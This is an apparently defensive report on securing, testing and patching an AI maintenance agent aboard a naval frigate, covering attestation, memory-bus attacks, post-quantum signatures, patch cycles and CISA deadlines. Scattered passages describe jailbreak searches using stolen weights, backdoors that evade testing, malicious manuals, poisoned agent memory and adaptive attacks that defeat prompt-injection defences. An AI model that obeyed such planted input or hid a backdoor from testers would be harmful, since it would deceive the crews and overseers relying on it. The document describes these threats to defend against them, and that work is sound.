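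Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) reported similar results in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU*, with a slowdown below 7% for most typical requests and almost none for the largest models. They found that nearly all of the delay came from moving data between the processor and the accelerator. Large models spend more of their time computing, so the transfers matter less. Some of the researchers work for Phala, which sells confidential computing, but the agreement between the two studies makes the figures more credible.

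At these rates, a maintenance plan that normally takes a minute to produce would take a few seconds longer. Speed is therefore a weak reason for the Navy to leave the protection off, although a system that has to respond within milliseconds would need its own measurements. Both studies predate the newest accelerators.

### Attacks on the memory

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that defeat these environments. All three require physical access to the server, because the attacker has to put a small device between the processor and its memory. DDR4 and DDR5 are two generations of memory, and current servers mostly use DDR5.

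| Attack | Memory | Equipment cost | Systems affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and, through stolen keys, NVIDIA accelerators |

According to The Hacker News (2025), TEE.fail used off-the-shelf electronics and in some cases extracted secret attestation keys from fully updated machines that still had trusted status. The researchers are from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix. Earlier work had put the cost of equipment for this kind of attack at around $170,000.

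Stealing an attestation key does more damage than stealing one machine's data, because the thief can sign a report for software that is not running, and a checker cannot tell the report from a real one. SecurityWeek reported that stolen keys also undermine NVIDIA's protection, so an attacker can run an AI workload without protection while the customer receives false proof that it is protected.

The attacks exploit a trade-off that chip designers made to protect large amounts of memory. The encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, and an observer can recognise repeats. Intel's original SGX used a stronger method that avoided this, but at first it protected only about 128 megabytes, and a language model needs hundreds or thousands of times as much.

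Neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix for TEE.fail, according to SC Media. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), its reply to the TEE.fail researchers, AMD says that SEV-SNP is not designed to stop physical attacks, which is consistent with its earlier technical documents. But many customers bought the technology so that they would not have to trust the building's owner, who has physical access to the hardware.

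### Captured and unattended equipment

A guarded data centre has locks, cameras and staff records, so an attacker who opens a server there risks being noticed. If the customer trusts the operator, these attacks add little danger. But an enemy who captures a drone can take it to a laboratory and work on it for months, with much better equipment than the researchers had. An unattended sensor station on a remote coast is nearly as exposed, and an intruder might put it back into service after attacking it.

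Armed forces sometimes lose equipment to other countries. In 2001 a US Navy EP-3 surveillance aircraft made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan, and its crew failed to destroy all the classified material on board. In 2011 Iran captured an American RQ-170 drone and put it on display.

Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs) have physical weaknesses too. In 2024 a hardware researcher known as stacksmashing recovered a laptop's disk encryption key in under a minute with about $10 of parts. The laptop's TPM was a separate chip and released the key without asking for a PIN. Newer computers often build the TPM into the processor, which prevents that particular attack.

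Suppose the frigate launches a drone that carries an edge model, and the drone crashes on an enemy beach. A key stolen from the drone could help the enemy impersonate the agent's server if the ship's key server accepts a report from any genuine Intel or AMD processor. The Navy can prevent this by having the key server accept only machines registered for that job. It should also remove the lost drone from every other list of approved machines, which requires units to report losses quickly.

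The enemy might still get the weights. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou and colleagues, 2023) showed that researchers with access to a model's weights could automatically search for text that makes it ignore its safety training. An enemy with a copy of the drone's model could search the same way for attacks on every other ship that uses it. A device likely to be captured should therefore carry a small model made for its own job and credentials that expire soon after launch.

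### Does a matching report make the agent safe?

A matching report shows that a particular machine loaded particular files. Like a valid signature, it does not show that those files are harmless, so a backdoored model or a harness with a programming error can pass every time. The Langflow servers that attackers took over in 2025 could have produced matching reports, because they were running the version their owners had installed.

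Attestation also cannot show how the model will respond to a new input. A malicious manual can change the model's behaviour without changing its weights. Evidence about behaviour has to come from tests, and attestation can show that the ship is running the model that was tested. This is useful because a laboratory's results for one version prove little about a ship that has loaded another without anyone noticing.

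Most reports describe what a machine loaded at start-up. If an intruder later exploits a flaw in the running harness and changes its code in memory, the registers do not change, so an hourly report would contain the same clean values as before. Regular restarts from measured files remove the intruder, who can still return through the same flaw until somebody patches it.

Every patch requires new approved values, because a new version of the operating system, the PDF library or the harness produces a new hash, as does a single changed byte in the weights. If the crew installs an update before the key server has the new values, the agent cannot reach the parts database. If old values stay on the list indefinitely, an attacker can restore a vulnerable version and still receive a credential.

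The simplest solution is for the Navy to finish testing each update, then send it with a signed list of its expected measurements. The key server accepts both the old and new measurements for a short period, in case the crew needs to roll back, then removes the old ones. Firmware is harder because suppliers do not always publish the expected values, so the Navy may have to measure a clean reference server ashore. A fleet with ten slightly different server models could need ten lists.

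This work is worthwhile for a server that holds sensitive credentials. For a computer with no secrets and no link to other systems, secure boot may be enough, because no other machine would act on the report.

### The cryptography beneath signed code

Secure boot, signed updates and attestation reports depend on signatures that an attacker cannot forge. Many of today's signatures use RSA, in which the public key includes a number *n* that is the product of two large primes, *p* and *q*. Anyone who works out *p* and *q* from *n* can compute the private key and sign malicious firmware that the server will accept as the manufacturer's.

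Ordinary computers cannot do this for the 2,048-bit keys in common use. A sufficiently large quantum computer could, and could also break the elliptic-curve signatures that many other devices use. Post-quantum cryptography replaces both with methods that should resist quantum and ordinary computers. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) lists the standards that NIST wants to retire and their replacements.

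Encrypted messages are already at risk because an adversary can record them today and decrypt them later. A forged signature is useful only while a device still trusts the old key, so the risk to signed code depends on how long the device stays in service. A server that the Navy will scrap in 2029 is probably safe, but a radar controller that will run until 2050 may not be.

The hash in the register update is much less vulnerable to known quantum attacks. A bigger problem is that the hash function may be outdated. The older TPM 1.2 standard uses SHA-1, and in 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. An attacker who can prepare a harmless file and a malicious one with the same hash could get the harmless file approved and later substitute the malicious one.

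### What did AI find in late 2026?

In early November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1,024-bit RSA. According to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026), one gets around older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring keys in bulk.

Few new systems should be affected, because NIST barred federal agencies from creating signatures with such short keys after 2013. But a ship's controller from 2005 may have a 1,024-bit public key fixed in its boot chip. Its owner should treat that signature check as weak and plan to replace the controller.

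Anthropic's findings, published on 30 November, concern lattice cryptography, which underlies two of NIST's post-quantum standards, ML-DSA and ML-KEM. A server could use ML-DSA signatures to check firmware. ML-KEM lets two machines agree on a secret key, for example to protect the link that carries an update.

An internal Claude model found a quantum algorithm that solves some of the underlying problems in quasi-polynomial time, so the work grows much more slowly with key size than researchers had believed. As an illustration, when *n* is 1,024, an attack that takes 2ⁿ steps needs 2¹⁰²⁴, while one that takes *n* to the power log₂ *n* needs only 2¹⁰⁰. A real algorithm also has fixed overhead, which can be large enough to make it slower than older methods at any key size people use.

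According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, the new quantum attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA at their present sizes needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already impractical. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers. CIRG expects the quantum attack to improve soon, but does not know whether the improvements will reduce the computation needed to break the standards.

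On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and "remains confident" in its standards. It also urged organisations to move to post-quantum cryptography faster, starting with critical systems, and called for an urgent review of earlier projections because AI is advancing so quickly. These positions are compatible because the older methods are easier to break with a quantum computer than the new ones, so delay would leave systems with the weaker protection.

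The NCSC, Britain's cybersecurity agency, also called for urgent action but kept its existing timetable. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that the agency did not see the lattice findings as a reason to change its plans.

### An undisclosed discovery

A separate discovery may matter more for equipment already at sea. In the same week, American agencies said, without giving details, that AI companies had disclosed advances affecting some cryptography now in use. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said the discovery was new and valid, but would not name the affected algorithms or say whether an attack needs a quantum computer (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

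The American agencies and Whitehouse all said there was no immediate threat, or at least no widespread one. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to use the discovery and said it would remain "the domain of national security". This is more reassuring for bank customers than for a navy, whose adversaries are other states. Only a small group knows which algorithms are affected, so the frigate's owner cannot check whether its server uses one.

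Keenan Skelly of Divergent Labs took a calmer view in *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026), saying that nobody had broken RSA and that the National Security Agency (NSA) had given the same advice before, so only the urgency had changed. This fits the public evidence, although Skelly had no more access to the secret findings than other outsiders.

### Buying equipment that will last

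A root of trust is reliable because it is permanent, but that also makes it hard to upgrade. If the fixed program in the frigate's server can check only RSA signatures, no update can add another method. The manufacturer could add a post-quantum check to the firmware, but an attacker who can forge an RSA signature could replace that firmware. As gHale reports, the NSA warns that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust may be impossible to update after purchase, and that owners may have to replace the hardware.

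*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. An executive order now requires federal agencies to complete the change by 2030 instead of 2035. Britain's timetable calls for the highest-priority systems to move by the end of 2030, and Whitehouse said such dates "aren't optional".

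A buyer still has to choose among post-quantum methods. The NSA's approved list includes ML-DSA and two older designs for signing software and firmware, LMS and XMSS. These two depend only on hash functions, so the lattice findings do not affect them. But each signature uses up a one-time key, and a manufacturer that accidentally reuses a key may let an attacker forge signatures. A company that signs a few dozen firmware releases a year from one well-guarded machine can manage this risk.

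CIRG encourages hybrids, which combine methods based on different mathematics. The frigate's next server could require both an ML-DSA signature and an LMS signature on its firmware, so an attacker would have to break both. These signatures are larger than RSA's. An RSA-2048 signature is 256 bytes, while an ML-DSA signature at the highest security level is 4,627 bytes. The extra size is trivial for a server but can be a problem for a tiny sensor.

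NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) recommends designing systems, including their hardware and firmware, so that owners can replace cryptographic algorithms without interrupting operations. For a root of trust, the manufacturer could build in several algorithms and a switch that permanently disables any that fail. The switch needs protection, or an attacker could use it to disable the stronger algorithm.

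Replacing the frigate's current server may have to wait until the ship's next long refit. Until then, the Navy can configure the server to accept firmware updates only through a port inside the locked compartment, not over the network, and require two people to be present. An attacker with a forged signature would then also have to get aboard the ship.

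## How should routine patches be tested and installed?

The chip that starts the frigate's server may never change, but the software above it will need patches every few weeks. Most of these patches are routine. They arrive on the supplier's regular schedule and fix flaws that, as far as anyone knows, attackers have not yet used. *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2022), written for NIST and intended for organisations of every kind, compares routine patching to servicing a fleet of vehicles. DoD's department-wide manual, *Cybersecurity Activities Support Procedures* (2023), refers units to the guide for acting on warnings about vulnerabilities.

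### The routine cycle

Suppose the supplier of the frigate's PDF library releases a patch for a minor flaw. The cycle has six steps.

1. **Inventory.** The Navy keeps a list of the software on each machine, down to individual libraries, along with facts such as who uses the machine and when it can restart. Souppaya and Scarfone reject the old habit of updating this list monthly or quarterly and want software to update it constantly. A ship that is out of contact can't report constantly, so the copy ashore will sometimes be wrong.
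2. **Notice.** The security team learns of the flaw from the supplier or a public database, and finds the library on twelve ships.
3. **Prioritise.** The team weighs the severity of the flaw against the importance of the machine. Flaws that attackers are already using can have much shorter deadlines, down to three days for some under a federal directive that CyberScoop described.
4. **Test.** Staff check the patch's signature, then try it on a copy of the ship's server ashore.
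5. **Install.** The crew checks the signature again, because somebody could have altered the patch on its way to the ship, then installs it and restarts whatever uses the library.
6. **Verify.** A scan confirms that the new version is running. A program that nobody restarted may still have the old library in memory. Checks continue after that, since restoring a backup could bring the flaw back.

No organisation has time to plan a separate response to every flaw. Souppaya and Scarfone therefore advise sorting machines into maintenance groups, each with a plan agreed in advance. The frigate's agent could be in a group that restarts on any quiet night with the engineering officer's permission. The radar would be in another group that restarts only in port. Machines that nobody can patch get their own group and a plan, usually based on isolating them from the network.

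### How an IAVA reaches a ship

US Cyber Command decides which vulnerabilities US military units must fix, and a vulnerability notice can be an order. These orders now pass through the Department of Defense Cyber Defense Command and carry deadlines that depend on the category of the flaw, according to Axonius (2026), a company that sells software for matching the orders to affected machines. The most urgent notices are Information Assurance Vulnerability Alerts (IAVAs), and less urgent ones go out as bulletins and technical advisories.

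An alert about the PDF library would first reach the Navy's cyber organisation, which would acknowledge it and pass it to the office responsible for the agent. That office would work out which ships have the library and when each can install the patch. In a 2008 message, the U.S. Marine Corps required its programme managers to publish a plan for every such notice, including any temporary protections. Later practice is similar. The Department of Defense expects each service to keep a schedule for patches, scan again after installing them, and report any risk it has accepted.

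Patches often come from a repository run by the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), whose staff check each patch's source and confirm that nobody has altered it. The repository covers approved software in general use. The frigate's harness was written for one customer, so its contractor would have to supply patches for it separately. The contractor cannot take over all of the patching, because DoD allows only its own organisations to run the process of carrying out Cyber Command's orders.

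Cyber Command can disconnect a system whose owner does not comply. It first consults the affected organisations about the effect on operations, according to the encyclopedia article *Information assurance vulnerability alert*. Disconnection is a weaker threat to a ship at sea, which may already be disconnected, than to an office network.

IAVAs work best for an agent's commercial parts, such as its operating system or libraries, because an alert can identify a faulty version and a scanner can find it. A badly worded tool description has no version in a public catalogue, so the frigate's owner has to find such problems another way.

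### Why a library update can change an agent's behaviour

DoD advises retesting the model after a fix to the infrastructure layer. Even a patch that leaves the model's weights unchanged may still affect its output, which depends on more than the weights.

One reason is that computers round the numbers inside a model, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00, because each small addition is rounded away. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01. A new driver or mathematics library may change the order to run faster. If "inspect" and "replace" are almost tied as the model's next word, the rounding difference can decide which one it picks, and that word affects the rest of the work order.

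Yuan, Li and colleagues measured the effect in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They used settings that should produce the same answer every time, then changed only the type and number of accelerators and how many requests the system processed together. One reasoning model's accuracy varied by up to 9%. They did not test driver updates, but these can change the arithmetic in the same way.

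Ordinary mistakes can do more damage than rounding. In September 2025 Anthropic described three infrastructure bugs that had worsened its Claude models' answers over the previous weeks. One sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. At first it affected 0.8% of requests to one model, but after a routine change to how Anthropic spread work among its servers, the share reached 16% in the worst hour. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic's usual tests missed the problems, partly because the models often recovered from isolated errors.

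Updates to tools and libraries can also change what the model reads. A new version of a PDF library might extract a table's columns in a different order and put the part numbers beside the wrong bearings. An updated database tool might return 20 results at a time instead of 100, and the model might then treat a part on the second page as out of stock. Neither change is a defect, and the supplier's tests would pass.

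An update can just as easily change a model's output format. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared two versions of GPT-4 released three months apart. The share of programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the newer version put extra formatting marks around the code. A person would barely notice the marks, but a harness that expected plain code would have rejected most of the answers.

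Testers also need to know how much the agent's behavior varied before the patch. Thinking Machines Lab (2025) sent one question to a model 1,000 times, with random sampling turned off, and got 80 different answers. Comparing one run before the patch with one run after it therefore shows little about the patch's effect.

### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose the patched agent completes *n* test jobs without a failure, and each job has the same unknown probability *p* of failing. The probability of a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, testers can rule out any value of *p* that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The largest value left satisfies

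(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

The solution is *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. It therefore takes about 3,000 clean trials to support a claim that the agent fails less than once in 1,000 jobs.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Time at one minute each |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 30 minutes |
| 300 | 1.0% | 5 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 50 hours |
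| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 3 weeks |

Even at a 0.1% failure rate, a ship whose agent handles 20 jobs a day could have a failure every 50 days, and a group of twelve such ships could have one about every four days. A single failure during the test raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the testers would need roughly 4,750 trials to support the same claim.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Running the same 50 fault reports 60 times each gives 3,000 runs but covers only 50 situations. Notes the agent saves during one job can affect the next, so testers should clear its memory between trials unless they are testing the memory itself. The test jobs must also resemble real jobs and occur in the same proportions. Finally, a person or program must recognise every failure, which is easy when the agent gives a part number that doesn't exist but hard when it suggests a plausible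 repair that won't work.

An attacker breaks these assumptions on purpose. The test estimates how often the agent fails on ordinary jobs, but an attacker looks for an input that makes it fail every time. A model with a backdoor can pass all 3,000 test jobs if none of them contains the trigger. Attackers can also keep trying. If an agent fails on one malicious manual in 1,000, an attacker who sends 1,000 different manuals has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

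*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed that testing with a fixed set of attacks can be misleading. It examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. After a patch, the Navy should therefore have people or programs search for a successful attack, and report the result separately from the failure rate on ordinary jobs.

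### Matching the test to the patch

Nobody could run 3,000 trials and an attack exercise for every routine patch on every system. DoD expects its AI office and system owners to agree on performance thresholds, but does not set a number of trials. The frigate's owner could reduce the work by first testing the harness with a fake model, as the harness's developers did. Those tests take minutes. If the harness still rejects unknown parts and unapproved orders, the owner can focus the slower tests with the real model on errors that the harness cannot catch.

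A regression test, which checks whether a change has broken something that worked before, also needs fewer trials if the old and new versions are given the same jobs. Suppose both versions are given 1,000 jobs and their results differ on 15, with the patch fixing three and breaking twelve. If the patch made no overall difference, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 3.5% of the time, so the testers should look at the twelve failures before going further. If the split were eight to seven, they would have little reason to think the patch had made the system worse overall.

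Under Britain's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), developers should treat a major update to an AI system as a new version of the model and repeat their security testing and evaluation. The code does not define "major". On the frigate, the term would plainly cover a new model or a third tool, but not a corrected spelling in a menu. A new version of the program that runs the model is harder to classify, and the evidence on rounding and infrastructure bugs is a reason to count it as major until a comparison shows little change. The authorizing official decides separately whether a change also needs a new authorization.

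### Staged rollout

Even good laboratory testing will miss some problems, so Souppaya and Scarfone recommend installing a routine patch first on a small group of machines, which they call canaries. If the canaries work normally, the rollout expands. Users get some choice about when to install the patch, but at the end of a grace period the organisation installs it anyway or cuts unpatched machines off from the network.

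In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The update was a small data file, a type the company sent to all its customers at once. CrowdStrike withdrew the file within an hour and a half, but many of the crashed computers could not download the correction, and staff had to repair them by hand. The company then began releasing such files in stages. For the same reason, an agent's prompts, tool definitions and lists of approved parts need the same staging as program code.

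The Navy could first patch one ship of the frigate's class in port, where engineers can get aboard quickly, then three ships at sea, and finally the rest. A canary reveals a crash within minutes but is much less useful for finding rare errors. One ship that handles 20 jobs a day would complete 280 in two weeks, and even if none failed, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1% by the 3/*n* rule.

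### Rollback

If a patch causes trouble, the quickest remedy is often to return to the version that worked. Containers make this easier, as DoD notes, because the old image can stay on the disk beside the new one. The crew stops the new container and starts the old one. The officer should know beforehand what would justify a rollback, such as two wrong part numbers in a day, so that nobody has to argue about it during a watch.

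Rolling back a patch does not recall orders that the agent has already sent, and the old version may not be able to read notes that the new one saved. The engineers should therefore copy the agent's memory before installing the patch, and test the rollback as well as the installation. Rollback also restores the flaw that the patch removed, so the crew may have to stop loading outside manuals until a corrected patch arrives.

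### Different versions at the same time

During a staged rollout, old and new versions run side by side, which matters more for agents that exchange messages. Suppose an agent on each ship sends part requests to a planning agent ashore. The updated agents count bearings in boxes of ten, while the planning agent still counts them singly. Each agent passes its own tests, but a ship that requests three boxes receives three bearings.

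In August 2012, such a mismatch cost the trading firm Knight Capital about $460 million in 45 minutes. A technician had installed new trading software on only seven of the firm's eight servers. The new software reused an old on-off setting, which on the eighth server still activated a function the firm had stopped using years before. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the other seven servers, which made them behave like the eighth. The case did not involve AI, but it shows that rollback, as well as mixed versions, can cause harm.

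To keep agents compatible during an upgrade, engineers usually put a version number in each message and make every new release able to read the previous format. They can then upgrade the receiving agents before the senders. Tests need to cover the version combinations that will occur. Four agents with two possible versions each have 16 combinations, but upgrading them in a fixed order leaves only five to test.

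### The Update Framework

The program that installs patches is an attractive target because whoever controls it can install anything. A signature on each patch stops simple forgeries, but it doesn't stop an attacker from offering an old patch with a valid signature or hiding that a newer one exists. The Update Framework (TUF), an open design that grew out of academic research published in 2010, addresses these attacks by dividing signing among four roles.

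| Role | What it signs | Where the Navy might keep its keys |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of valid keys for every role | In separate safes, offline |
| Targets | The name, size and hash of each update | Offline, with the release team |
| Snapshot | The current version number of the targets list | On the update server |
| Timestamp | The hash of the latest snapshot, with an early expiry date | On the update server |

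When the frigate's updater looks for a patch, it works through the signed files in order.

1. It collects any new root files one at a time. Enough holders of both the old and the new keys must have signed each one.
2. It checks the timestamp file's signature and expiry date, and confirms that its version number is not lower than that of the last one it accepted.
3. It downloads the snapshot and checks it against the timestamp, then does the same for the targets list against the snapshot.
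4. It downloads the patch and compares its size and hash with the targets list.

The updater rejects a forged patch because the attacker lacks the targets keys, and the Navy can require signatures from two of three keys so that one stolen key is not enough. It also rejects an old patch, because version numbers may not go down. In a freeze attack, an attacker keeps sending the ship last month's files so that it appears to be up to date, but the timestamp eventually expires and the updater reports a problem. The snapshot prevents an attacker from combining parts of different releases.

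An intruder who takes over the update server gets the snapshot and timestamp keys. They can hold updates back but cannot make the ship install a patch the release team never signed. TUF does not protect the ship if the release team signs a harmful update, as SolarWinds did in 2020, so the Navy still has to test what it signs.

The ban on old versions complicates an intentional rollback. To roll back, the release team can publish a new targets list that has a higher version number but points to the earlier container. The updater accepts the list as new, and the ship gets the older software.

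### Updating a ship that is out of contact

Over the frigate's two-megabit-per-second link to shore, a 200-megabyte library patch takes about 13 minutes to send, while a 100-gigabyte model takes more than four and a half days. The Navy can therefore send small patches over the link and deliver new weights on disk when the ship is in port. Containers also reduce how much must be sent, because they consist of layers and the ship needs only those that have changed.

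A disk can carry malware as well as patches. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian centrifuges and became public in 2010, spread partly on USB sticks. The crew should open an update disk on a separate computer, scan it, and let the updater check the signed files as if they had come over the network.

Expiry dates cause more difficulty. A one-day timestamp is sensible for an office, but on a ship that is out of contact for six weeks, the updater would end up rejecting every file on board. The Navy could issue its ships timestamps that last two months, but an attacker who can block the link could then hide a new patch for up to that long. The updater also needs a trustworthy clock, since an attacker who sets the clock back can make an expired file look current.

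A ship that has been away may have missed several releases, and laboratories often test only the step from the last version to the next. A frigate might go straight from version 4 to version 9, with notes written by version 4 still in the system's memory. Somebody should test that jump ashore before the ship arrives, using a copy of the ship's actual configuration.

The best time to install a routine patch is during a maintenance window, a period the commander has agreed to in advance. On the frigate, this could be a night at anchor when no urgent repairs are pending. The window has to be long enough to install the patch and roll it back, so if installation takes 40 minutes and rollback takes 30, an hour is too short.

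### Decades of postponed maintenance

The armed forces often fail to keep to this cycle. In September 2026 Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who heads both DISA and the Pentagon's cyber defence command, said the military had "postponed and deferred" the upkeep of its networks for three decades (Lawrence, 2026, *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’*). He wants the delays to end, and wants staff to treat a network like a tank or a ship, whose readiness commanders already track. He added that AI lets attackers chain flaws that each seem insignificant. If he is right, leaving low-rated flaws until last is riskier than it used to be.

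Stanton's remarks are a senior officer's judgement, and he gave no count of overdue patches. The department's inspector general (DoW OIG) reviewed twelve audits, issued between March 2019 and May 2026, that together made 41 recommendations on vulnerabilities and patching. In the most recent, auditors found that the Air Force did not always deal with critical vulnerabilities. In another, they found that contractors holding military information had not fixed flaws on time, although their contracts required it. DoW OIG describes a backlog that grows as staff miss tests, delay approvals and install patches inconsistently.

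The problem also dates back to at least 2012, when an audit found that units did not effectively correct weaknesses identified by the military's own test attackers. Nextgov's *DOD’s Inconsistent Mitigation of Cyber Vulnerabilities Is a Waste, Pentagon’s Watchdog Says* (2020) covered a follow-up in which auditors still found inconsistent repairs.

DoW OIG chose reports that dealt with these problems, so the audits do not show how common the problems are across the department's roughly four million computers. The department had carried out 35 of the 41 recommendations, so it does respond to audits. Civilian organisations are not obviously better. Paubox's *CISA orders agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws within three days* cites figures from the telecoms company Verizon, according to which organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a list of those known to be under attack, with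 a median time of 43 days.

*Enhancing Cybersecurity and Cyber Resiliency of Weapon Systems* (Snyder and Heitzenrater, 2024) found that cybersecurity was not central to the Air Force's plans for maintaining its equipment. The units that monitored the systems day to day lacked written instructions and approved tools designed for them. These findings come from a review of policy and research and from the two RAND analysts' experience with the Air Force, so they describe a gap in planning and do not measure patching delays.

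### Why operators wait

Operators have good reasons to be cautious about patches. Software in a weapon often runs in real time on hardware made for it, and Snyder and Heitzenrater point out that weight, heat and delay limit what anyone can change. A patch that adds a few milliseconds of delay is harmless on an office computer but could matter in a missile's guidance system. Snyder and Heitzenrater want the programme office to approve every configuration change inside a weapon system. This is safer than letting each unit improvise, but it adds another wait before a patch can be installed.

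Souppaya and Scarfone list other legitimate causes of delay. A manufacturer may have to test and certify an update before customers install it, and may withdraw support from anyone who installs it sooner. Staff may need training on a changed screen, or another program may need an update first. Stanton himself described the worst case, in which an agent changes a network setting and cuts off a soldier's radio during a firefight, and called that risk unacceptable.

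Waiting makes the eventual patch harder to install because new patches often depend on earlier ones. A crew that has skipped six routine updates must install all of them when an urgent one arrives, with less time to test. Souppaya and Scarfone also criticise the habit of treating an outage from patching as self-inflicted and an outage from an attack as somebody else's fault. The frigate's captain can choose which night to install a patch but not when an attack happens.

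A planned delay is much less dangerous than one that nobody tracks. The Navy could let a captain postpone a routine patch once, provided the captain records the reason, puts a temporary protection in place and sets a new date. A second postponement would need the agreement of someone ashore who can see how many other ships are still waiting to install the patch.

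## When should a patch be rushed?

A captain can postpone most patches until a quiet night, but some flaws are too dangerous to leave open that long. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (June 2026), a binding operational directive for civilian agencies, uses four questions to identify these flaws and set a deadline for each patch.

When deciding whether to rush a patch, agencies must consider whether the machine is exposed, meaning untrusted people can reach it over a public network such as the internet. They must also consider whether the flaw is in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, a list of flaws that attackers have already used. Agencies must then consider whether an attacker could reliably automate the whole attack, from finding a target to breaking in, and whether a successful attack would give the attacker total or only partial control of the software.

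CISA publishes its answers to every question except whether a machine is exposed, which depends on where an agency has put it. Automox, which sells patching software, says a machine counts as exposed if any detection method shows that outsiders can reach it.

### The deadlines

CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE*, a guide from a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the deadline for all 16 combinations of answers:

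| In KEV? | Exposed? | Automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Not automatable, partial control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3 days + check | 3 days | 3 days + check | 14 days |
| Yes | No | 3 days + check | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | 3 days | 14 days | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | No | 60 days | 60 days | Next upgrade | Next upgrade |

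"Check" means forensic triage, in which staff look for signs that an attacker has already broken in. "Next upgrade" means the machine's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild. The deadlines are in calendar days, so a team that learns of an urgent flaw on a Friday has to work through the weekend.

The table follows a simple rule, reported in The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities*. If total control counts as a yes, every flaw with at least three yeses has a three-day deadline, and no other flaw does. Some summaries are less accurate. *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), by the security company Tenable, says agencies have three days for any KEV flaw that gives total control, but they have 14 days if the machine is isolated and attackers cannot automate the attack.

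### One flaw on two servers

Suppose the frigate's harness uses an open-source component to receive fault reports. Researchers discover that a specially written report lets anyone who can reach the component run commands on the server without logging in. An attacker could automate this and gain total control, but nobody has seen it happen, so the flaw is not in the KEV catalog.

A Navy office ashore runs the same harness on a server that contractors reach over the internet. Under CISA's table, the office would have three days to install the patch. The frigate's server accepts connections only from the ship's internal network, so its crew would have 60 days.

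If CISA then adds the flaw to the catalog, both servers must be patched within three days and checked for intruders. Isolation no longer gives the ship extra time to patch. The 2025 Langflow flaw had the same three properties.

The exposure question covers network connections, but a malicious manual can reach an isolated ship over an approved link or on a disk. GCVE's *CVE-2025-6965* (2025) describes a flaw in SQLite, a small database engine that a harness might use to store an agent's notes. In April 2026 CISA recorded a demonstration of the flaw but no attacks, and judged that exploiting it could give an attacker total control but could not be automated. Under those ratings, an exposed server must be patched within 14 days, while an isolated one can wait for its next major upgrade. That might be next year for an office computer, but a frigate might not have a refit for several years, so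 the Navy would need a firmer limit, such as the next port visit.

A flaw in the harness's own code may never receive a CVE number, because the harness was written for one customer. CISA would then publish no ratings for the flaw and could not list it, so the Navy and the contractor would have to answer all four questions themselves.

### Checking for an intruder

"Applying a patch generally does not evict a threat actor," CISA said when it announced the directive. An intruder who got in before the patch may have created an account or stolen a password, and either will still work afterward.

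CISA's guidance includes a timetable for the check, which lawyers at Covington summarised on the blog Inside Privacy. It starts when CISA adds a flaw to the KEV catalog. Within two hours, staff identify the systems that have the flaw and set up a way to communicate that does not depend on them. During the first day, they copy evidence that would disappear if the computer lost power, such as the contents of its memory, and then install the patch. They also start to contain the affected systems, taking care not to destroy evidence or alert the intruder. On the second day, they look for stolen data, unauthorised logins and ways for the intruder to return. They finish a report by the end of the third day.

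The directive is vague about what counts as forensic triage. IANS's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) predicts that it will mostly mean searching logs for known signs of an attack. Such a search could miss an intruder who used new methods.

An agent needs extra checks. The patch for the fault-report component would not remove a false note that an intruder had saved in the agent's memory, and the model would keep reading that note on later jobs. Staff can compare the prompts and tool descriptions with approved copies, but the memory changes with every job, so they would have to read the notes or restore a copy from before the attack.

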